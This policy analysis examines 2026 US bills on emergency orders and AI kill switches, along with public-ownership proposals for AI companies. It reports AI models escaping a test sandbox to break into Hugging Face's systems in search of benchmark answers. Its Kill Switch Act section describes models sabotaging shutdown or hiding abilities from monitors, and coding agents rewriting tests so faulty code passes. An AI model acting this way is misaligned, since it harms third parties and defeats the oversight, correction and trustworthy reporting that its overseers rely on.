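### The Hugging Face breach and the speed of AI research

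In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The agent turned out to be OpenAI's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had left an isolated test environment and compromised the company's production systems while looking for the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could carry out complex attacks. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reported that OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised stronger protections for future training and tests.

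The breach was a small case of external harm, since OpenAI ran the test and another company suffered the break-in. It also happened during internal work, and one of the two models had not yet been released, so a rule that applies only to releases would not have covered it.

Research on AI's contribution to its own development supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a crude measure of progress. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is better evidence because METR is independent and had access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the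 research. Later that month, OpenAI reported that, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents completed an estimated 46% of those they were given in October without help, up from 23% in March. The agents were still weak at some jobs, and succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

These reports came too late to prompt the bills, but they strengthen the case for a power over what happens inside a company. They also illustrate the information gap. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but the public still cannot check the estimate.

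### How an emergency order would work under the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was one of the original cosponsors. The bill comes from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and other later training. Officials could raise this threshold but not lower it, which is an odd choice because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

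An emergency order would go through these stages:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem and respond, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the company receives it. The order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. Congress gets a copy within three days.
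3. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and must show the company all the information behind the order. The burden is on the Secretary to demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. That lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.
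5. The company can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington. The judge may set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The Secretary must also lift an order once the danger has passed and report to Congress twice a year on how the department has used the power. These requirements improve on the June letter to Anthropic, which gave no details of the danger and set no end date.

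The order can cover development and internal use as well as release, so it can reach a company that keeps a powerful model to itself. China's chatbot rules don't cover such a company, and the EU's AI Act may not. By default, the order also extends to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models that a developer trains largely on the original model's outputs. It can't recall open weights, because it binds only the developer and people who knowingly act in concert with the developer.

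The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". It doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, so officials and a company could reasonably disagree about whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm is material or remote. A risk might also count as "present" if it exists today but would cause no harm for years.

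The risk must also come through one of three routes: help with weapons that is not publicly available, an attack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. It is unclear whether Anthropic's defence in June, that weaker models could find the same software flaws, would work under this bill. The bill excludes information that people can already get elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model", and a rival chatbot is a foundation model.

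**Gaps in the evidence rules.** The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding behind a final order, but only if the Secretary has published methods for doing so. The Secretary can therefore avoid the assessment by never publishing any. The Secretary can also pick the officer who runs the hearing, so the department that issued the order may judge the company's objections to it.

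The department would get its information partly from auditors. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. These organisations could see unredacted records at any time, and would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk they found to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill relies mainly on these audits to make up for officials knowing less than developers, but the auditing profession it needs barely exists yet.

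Disobeying an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A company that stood to earn $2 billion from a release could pay the maximum fine for one violation for 200 days before using up those earnings, so the fine alone might not deter it. A wilful violation would also carry up to 10 years in prison, which an executive would probably take more seriously.

One clause makes this section of the bill the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause looks like a direct response to the June suspension, but it might not have prevented that suspension. Commerce's legal theory in June was partly that the models could reach foreign military intelligence services. An official who gave that as the main reason for a restriction could argue that the clause did not apply.

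### The AI Kill Switch Act and its trigger

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote a shorter and blunter bill. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at market prices. These companies must be able to stop the system from running, cut off users and shut it down completely, and must report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it.

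There are four kinds of covered incident:

- the system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

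If the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, determines that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, from suspending some accounts to a full shutdown.

The sponsors cite the Hugging Face breach and the June suspension as reasons for the bill, and the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) states that the bill addresses the problems behind both. The text fits neither very well. It excludes anything that happens during red-teaming or "other structured testing", so, as Tom's Hardware points out, an identical breach would apparently not trigger the power. The bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, so one could argue that a test ends when the model gets out, but a company's lawyers would argue the opposite. The bill also covers only systems that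 a company makes available to others, and the model in the breach was unreleased. The printed draft is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain the mismatch. In the case of Fable 5, nobody had reported a covered incident.

The press release also describes a power over systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, but under the bill's text, an incident must already have occurred. The government could therefore use the power before a $10 trillion harm only if a smaller incident came first.

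The trigger is too broad in another respect. Coding agents sometimes rewrite a test so that their faulty program passes it. An agent that does this is pursuing a goal nobody intended, which, read literally, is a loss-of-control scenario that could justify an order. The word "proportionate" limits how the Secretary may respond, and CISA's rules might narrow the coverage, but it would be simpler for Congress to add a requirement of serious danger.

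| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Apparently not covered |
| Length of the first order | 45 days at most | No limit |
| First review | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request | Reconsideration within five days of a petition |
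| When a court can step in | After a final order | As soon as the company petitions, within 60 days |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million a day |
| Prison | Up to 10 years if wilful | None |

CISA is also a doubtful choice to hold the power to order a shutdown, because its staff is depleted. The duty to keep a shutdown mechanism is easier to defend than that power. Keeping one costs little for a company that runs models on its own servers, and supporters argue that it could help sales. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast".

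### The state laws that Congress might override

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Officials would learn more about dangerous models under these laws, but the laws do not appear to include an emergency power to stop one.

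The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in all three areas. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the three laws as the target. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws, and their attorneys general could sue under the federal Act. A single national rule would save companies from reporting the same incident in several formats. But as the bill is written, the bar would apply from enactment, while large developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and arrange their first audit. For part of that year, nobody might be able to enforce either the state or the federal rules.

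An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act sets no end date. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic believes state rules should stand unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal.

### Where the bills stand

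Neither bill appears to have reached a vote on the House floor by early December. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is in committee, according to PolicyRisk's tracking page *AI Kill Switch Act*. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began with five cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had gone further (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

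Lieu called in August for Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act this year (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Amodei's outline and the employees' letter

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law that goes further than either bill. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a milder plan, in which the evaluator could not block a release.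 The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the two plans on this point and notes that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including the institutions to do the assessing, does not exist yet.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
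2. Outsiders test the models and audit the developers.
3. Evaluators work inside the companies with the same sort of access as employees.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The government can slow the frontier as a whole, including by blocking risky training.

The first two overlap with the FRONTIER Act, but the speed limit is new. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each generation took four months to build, a 75-day wait would cut the pace from about three generations a year to about two, assuming work stopped during the wait. In practice researchers would carry on with the older model, so the effect would be smaller. Evaluators could use the wait to find out what the new model does before it helps build the next one.

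This is the only proposal so far that deals directly with recursive self-improvement. Measurement is difficult because somebody has to decide what "much stronger" means, and a company could release many small improvements that never cross the line. The proposal also needs the embedded evaluators, because nobody outside can see which model a company's researchers are using.

Amodei opposes a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has meanwhile delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities. These steps are some evidence that a company can act against its short-term interest. But 14 days is far less than the period Amodei wants the law to require, and Anthropic can change its mind. Mowshowitz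 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

In an open letter of 28 July called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, collected interpretations of "pace". For Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, a pause means stepping on the brakes, whereas pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car, at least until someone can turn it off. Another commenter liked the idea but did not know how to measure the speed limit. The letter matters mainly because its signers are on the better-informed side of the information gap. They asked for tools that do not exist yet, so the letter is not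 really an endorsement of either bill.

### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry or its leading firms shape regulation for their own benefit. A rich company can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a new one, and a speed limit might preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it starts. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) takes nearly the opposite position to Sacks, wanting stronger regulation and less trust in executives, but similarly observes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow.

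It is reasonable to suspect that a proposal serves its author, but it can do so and still be right. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor a speed limit on much stronger models looks like a typical way to keep competitors out. The Act's heaviest duties fall on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so a start-up would escape them. A speed limit would bind the leader first and give rivals time to catch up.

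The industry would gain from other parts of the FRONTIER Act. The bill would remove three state laws and restrict the government's other ways of stopping a model. Developers would hire their own verifiers, as companies hire their financial auditors, and a verifier would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster it failed to foresee. The bill has some protection against verifiers favouring the developers that hire them. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored it. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether the verifiers were independent.

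Karpf's other criticism supports legislation. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects to Amodei's comparison of METR's voluntary monitoring with bank supervision, because bank supervisors have an effect only when the government can impose serious penalties. If the worry is that companies will write their own rules, leaving the matter to voluntary promises makes it worse. (Public ownership would change the companies' incentives more directly, with problems of its own.)

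### Free speech and orders made in advance

An order that stops a model before release may also be a prior restraint, a government action that prevents expression instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not settled whether it also protects a model's parameters or answers.

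The government's best reply is that breaking into a network is conduct, whether a person or a model does it. An order to disconnect an agent that attacks hospitals doesn't restrict anyone's opinions. Weapons instructions are harder for the government to restrict, because they are information. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, and the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. An order against open weights would probably face the strongest challenge, since posting a file for anyone to read and modify closely resembles publishing.

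The FRONTIER Act allows narrow orders, which would help it in court. The Secretary could stop a model from helping with one kind of attack without restricting its other uses. But the same clause lets an order single out "particular persons or categories of persons", and an administration could misuse that to cut off its critics.

The FRONTIER Act is weaker on timing. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and to carry the burden of proof there. Under the Act, the Secretary carries that burden only in the department's own hearing, and courts generally can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. They could hear a claim that this part of the law is unconstitutional, but it is unclear whether a company could use that claim to contest a particular order. A suspension as long as June's could therefore begin and end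 without any judge examining the evidence. The Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order that lapsed.

The AI Kill Switch Act allows an immediate petition to a court, but its orders have no time limit. Congress could combine early court review with a time limit. A provisional order would take effect at once and lapse after 45 days, and a judge could see the evidence within the first week, in private if necessary.

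## Public ownership of AI companies

Emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act would leave AI companies privately owned, while public ownership would make the state a shareholder. Supporters of public ownership want the public to share the money earned from AI, and they want someone other than founders and investors to steer the companies. A government that only wants the money can hold non-voting shares or raise a tax instead. To steer the companies, it needs voting shares, board seats and directors who understand the issues they vote on.

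### Bernie Sanders's bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, released the text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. The bill would use a tax to put half of every large AI company into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns. It covers developers that train a model with at least 10^25 operations, operators of large data centres, AI chip makers and robotics companies, if their gross receipts from AI exceed $200 million a year. Nvidia's AI business would therefore owe the tax, as would OpenAI.

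An AI company with other businesses would have 90 days to split up. Google would have to separate its AI models from its search engine, although the models now write many of the search results. An AI company also could not have a shareholder engaged in any other business. Read literally, this rule would force Amazon to give up its stake in Anthropic.

Each AI company would then pay a 50% tax in stock. Sanders told the Senate that the stock was "far more valuable" than the profits, according to Thomson Reuters. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, so existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. If the company underpaid, the state's share would rise to 60%.

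The tax would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from a new investor. The fund keeps its half of the company, which is now worth $110 billion, so its stake rises to $55 billion. The new investor has $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private shareholders with $45 billion instead of $50 billion, a loss equal to half the money raised. AI companies often raise money to pay for computing, so the tax would keep making growth expensive. Sanders may not mind, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

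An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the fund's shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. At most four members could belong to one party, but the minority leaders would not submit lists. A president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection might not hold, since President Trump dismissed a Federal Trade Commission member with similar protection in 2025.

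The commission would have five goals, none of which is profit: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The fund's directors on each company's board could pursue these goals at the other shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it.

With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needs a majority, and it would usually win, because private shareholders rarely all vote the same way. But executives, supervised by the board, decide whether to release a model, and shareholders don't vote on it, so the commission would have to work through its directors. They could ask to see internal models and test results months before a release, which is more than the European AI Office can count on. But the bill doesn't require them to pass anything on to a regulator, and the commission's public reports would leave out confidential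 company information.

Another clause bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, doubts that anyone could enforce this when the fund's directors at every company have the same goals. If courts did enforce it, the commission might be unable to get all the laboratories to delay their next models together. Arranging a joint delay is probably the most valuable thing a common owner could do for safety, because a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

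The whole scheme would also face a constitutional challenge. The government must pay for private property it takes, so a court would have to decide whether demanding half a company's shares is a tax or a taking.

### What the $1,000 payment depends on

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and proposes to pay out 5% of it a year, according to its press release *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. That is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 a year for each of about 340 million people. (The headline of *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), in the free-market magazine Reason, mistakes the yearly payment for a monthly one.) But the same 5% is also supposed to help pay for health care, education and housing, and Congress would have to approve the money every year.

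The estimate uses share prices from June and implies that the AI businesses together are worth $14 trillion. Share prices have since moved sharply. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite was about 12% below its October record on 5 November, and 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip stocks had lost a quarter of its value in two months. Those falls started from autumn highs rather than from June prices, so they do not prove that the fund would now be worth less than $7 trillion. If the fund lost a quarter of its value, the payout would drop to about $263 billion, or $770 a person.

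The tax itself would probably lower share prices too. Investors buy AI shares in the hope of large profits, and they would pay less for a company whose directors could put other goals first.

Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payment would lose income. This has happened in Alaska, whose oil fund the bill cites as a model. The fund's annual payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

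A bigger problem is the source of the cash. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the fund could not sell its stocks and that, according to Sanders, the money would come from dividends. The bill is slightly looser, barring only payouts that would require a sale. Either way, private shareholders would own the other half of each company and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion. Sanders acknowledged that many of them are not profitable, so the $1,000 can't be counted on in the early years.

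The restriction on selling protects the fund's votes, which it would lose if it sold its shares. But a fund that has to keep its money in AI to control the companies is less suited to the other aim of public ownership, earning income. For that aim, it is sensible to spread the money over many industries and countries, as Alaska and Norway do with their oil money.

### The Trump administration's talks and OpenAI's offer

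Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately pitching a government stake well before Sanders made his proposal public, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump took up the idea on 5 June, telling reporters, "It almost becomes a partnership with the American public." The stakes under discussion ranged from 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). His cabinet had not settled what to do with the shares. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, a new kind of savings account for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

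On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of the report, Altman's idea was for every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's. OpenAI's 5% would be worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. If the fund paid out 5% of that a year, each American would get about $6.

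| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's reported offer |
|---|---|---|
| State's share of each company | 50% | 5% |
| Companies | Any with over $200 million a year from AI | Leading American developers |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Votes and board seats | Both | None reported |
| Yearly payment per person at a 5% payout | About $1,000 | About $6 from OpenAI's shares alone |

Even if the 5% applied to every business that Sanders's bill covers, the payment would be only about $100. A 5% stake would also be too small to control a company, so it would do little for either aim. Altman has also suggested "universal basic compute", which would give every citizen an allowance of AI use to spend, sell or donate. Quartz describes this as a universal basic income that gives the AI companies a cut.

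Critics disagree about whether AI companies want the government to own a stake in them or are being pressed into it. Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that the laboratories may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A government that owned part of OpenAI would find it harder to let the company fail. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue an AI company, but the reports of OpenAI's offer mention no such rule. Mike Masnick argues nearly the opposite in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), describing the stake as a cut that Trump demands in return for not attacking the companies.

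The timing gives some reason to suspect a trade. In the weeks before the wide release of GPT-5.6, Altman was also discussing that release with Lutnick and Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). This means OpenAI was offering shares to officials who could delay its product. But there is no public evidence of a trade, and the idea of offering shares did not start with the dispute over GPT-5.6, because Altman had been promoting it for about a year.

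In July a person familiar with the matter described the conversations as "very preliminary", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A deal might also need an act of Congress. No deal appears to have followed by early December. Sanders's bill is no closer to becoming law. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and that Congress has only a month left.

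### The argument for nationalizing frontier models

Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, went further in May and argued for nationalizing parts of the industry. Khanna (2026) sets out their case in *Who should own AI?* before disagreeing with most of it.

Advocates of public ownership first point to the danger of misuse. Like AI, nuclear technology can serve both peaceful and destructive ends, and every state controls it, so perhaps states should control AI too. Khanna replies that guards can secure a reactor and inspectors can track uranium, but AI is code and know-how that has already spread to millions of laptops.

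That reply is stronger for older models than for new ones. A frontier model starts out on its developer's own servers, which a state could guard about as well as it guards a laboratory. Khanna accepts that the comparison partly holds for frontier models. But Chinese developers publish strong models that anyone can download, so nationalizing the American AI companies would protect the public only from abilities that the downloadable models still lack.

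Another weakness of the comparison with nuclear power is that private companies own most American nuclear power stations and run them under federal licences. The comparison therefore supports licensing AI at least as strongly as it supports public ownership.

Baig and Annett also worry about the power of a handful of companies, which are building systems that whole economies may depend on and whose wealth can buy political influence. Public ownership would weaken the companies' influence, but it would give control of their technology to whoever is in government. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to remove a limit on surveillance that the company wanted to keep.

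Their last argument is fairness. Public money paid for decades of the research behind AI, and the models were trained on text and pictures that millions of people made. Sanders's bill makes the same argument. That argument is a good reason to give the public a share of the proceeds, but a tax on AI profits could do so without state ownership. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested such taxes to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Shares have the advantage of gaining value before a company makes any profit, which could matter if profits are many years away.

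Khanna's most useful point is that the AI industry has layers that pose different problems. The danger comes mainly from frontier models. Chips and data centres raise questions about supply, while the thousands of small firms that build applications pose little catastrophic risk and need room to experiment. Sanders's bill does not distinguish between these layers, and would take half of a chipmaker or a robotics company as well as half of OpenAI.

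### Competition, speech and the public's say

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of public ownership, treating full state ownership as "hard" nationalization and equity stakes as "soft" nationalization. He argues that markets are a process of discovery in which many firms try different ideas, most of which fail. If the state were a co-owner, officials would have to decide which firms and technical methods deserved support, and they would tend to protect what they already owned. Thierer would use broad taxes and generally applicable regulation instead.

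The argument is convincing against a state that owns half of every large AI company. A start-up with a better idea would compete against firms whose success funds everyone's annual cheque, and it would owe half its shares as soon as its receipts passed $200 million. The argument is less convincing against a non-voting 5% stake. Officials can also favour a company when the state owns none of it, as critics suspected when Commerce suspended Anthropic's models in June.

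Thierer also appeals to the record of state control in communications. In 1918 the US government put the telephone network under the Post Office, which raised charges, and a year later the government gave the network back. The Defense Department had much more success with ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, but it was funding research on something new rather than taking over a working business.

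State ownership raises a more serious concern about speech for AI than it did for telephones, because chatbots write the answers people read, while telephone companies only carried what callers said. People ask chatbots about taxes, wars and elections, and a government that appointed half of a developer's board could press for answers that flatter it. Sanders's bill does not forbid this. A government can also influence answers without owning the company, as China does by having its regulator test chatbots' political answers. But directors can exert pressure in private, whereas a regulator usually has to issue a rule or an order that a company can challenge.

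Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that the question is whether the public will get a meaningful say in how a few companies remake work and public debate, and that the dispute over socialism misses this question. They point out that most countries in Europe and Asia hold shares in important firms, and that this has helped to keep jobs at home. But they criticize the Trump administration for acquiring stakes in more than two dozen companies with little or no public debate.

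Their best-known example is Intel. The administration took 10% of the chipmaker in 2025 in place of a grant, and by July 2026 the stake was worth five times what the government had paid. That serves the first aim of public ownership, at least on paper, but does little for the second, because a higher share price gives citizens no influence over what Intel does. Sanders's commission would be a better test of their argument, since it would have to publish its votes every quarter. Voters would still be several steps removed from any decision about a model. They would elect a Congress whose leaders draw up lists, from which a president picks commissioners, who then choose directors.

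### Would the state regulate a company it profits from?

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Financial Express that a stake would make the government "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) values a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion, and the government would gain if the company grew.

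In theory, owning a stake in an AI company gives a state only a weak incentive to allow a harmful release. Take the earlier example of a release that would earn a company $2 billion at an expected cost to society of $10 billion, leaving aside what customers gain. A state that owned 5% of the company would gain $100 million from the release, and a state that owned half would gain $1 billion. Either state should still stop it. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, a larger interest in the company's success than a 5% stake would add.

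Officials may not weigh it up that way, because the harm might never happen, while the share price would fall on the day they acted and everyone could see the loss. Unlike a tax on all companies, a stake also gives the state a reason to favour the firms in its portfolio. Altman's plan to include every leading laboratory would remove the temptation to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but not the temptation to protect all of them against newcomers and open-weight models. Citizens might add to the pressure. Alaskan politicians have campaigned on bigger payments from the oil fund, and a national AI payment would give voters a reason to resent a regulator who held back a profitable model.

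Experience elsewhere suggests that the worry is justified. The German state of Lower Saxony has been a shareholder in Volkswagen, one of the companies that Wilkins and Tucker mention, for decades, with a fifth of the votes and two seats on the supervisory board. Volkswagen still fitted millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and American regulators exposed the fraud. One scandal proves little, since private carmakers have cheated too. In a broader study published in 2016, the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared how government-owned and private facilities complied with American clean-air and drinking-water laws. They found that the government-owned facilities broke the rules more often and were less likely to face penalties.

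A state can reduce the conflict between owning a company and regulating it by separating the two roles. Norway owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, but the ministry that holds the shares does not run the offshore safety regulator. The United States could do something similar by giving the shares to a fund with no role in approving models, and giving the power to stop a model to an agency with no financial stake in the fund. Sanders's bill addresses part of the conflict by barring commissioners from owning AI shares and from working for an AI company for five years after they leave. But it makes the same commission responsible for both protecting the public and keeping the fund solvent.

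The Trump administration's existing stakes in companies have fewer safeguards than the 2008 rescue fund for banks and carmakers. When Congress created that fund, it also set up a special inspector general, an oversight panel and regular audits. Fortune (2026) found nothing comparable for today's portfolio, in which the government has invested about $27 billion. If Lutnick's Commerce Department held shares in OpenAI without such oversight, it could decide whether to restrict the company's next model, and the public might have no way to learn how much the decision had cost or earned the government.

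## A single AI project run by the state

Some writers and officials want the state to bring the strongest AI developers together in a single project under its direction. This goes further than government ownership of half of every AI company, which would leave the companies competing with one another. Supporters usually model the project on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. They want better protection against spies, less racing between American companies, and an elected government in charge of what may become a decisive weapon. Critics fear that a foreign rival would race harder or attack the project, and that nobody could remove the people who ran it.

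### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a single state-run AI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. The chapter forecasts that a government project will be under way by 2027 or 2028. It also predicts that the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily, Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site.

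The state wouldn't necessarily own the project. Aschenbrenner suggests a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies, or a relationship like the one between the Pentagon and Boeing. Boeing built bombers for the military and later used the technology in its 707 airliner. Similarly, companies would sell civilian applications of superintelligence once the most dangerous period had passed.

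One main argument for a state project is security. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a project, calls all the frontier laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning by the Chinese Communist Party. The other main argument concerns who makes urgent decisions. If AI research suddenly sped up, someone might have to decide within days whether to delay a training run by three months, amid reports that China had stolen the model. Aschenbrenner wants a government chain of command to make that decision rather than a chief executive, and thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow.

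The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI the first recommendation of its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024). MeriTalk reported that the commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in all cognitive domains. Commissioner Michael Kuiken described a looser arrangement than the name suggests, telling Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The recommendation doesn't clearly require the companies to merge, since several competing firms could hold such contracts.

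Other proposals involve several governments. One is a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that more than twenty countries fund together. One version, proposed in 2023 as the Multinational AGI Consortium, would give a single international body the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI. CERN is an odd model for this, because it publishes its results and has no monopoly on physics research.

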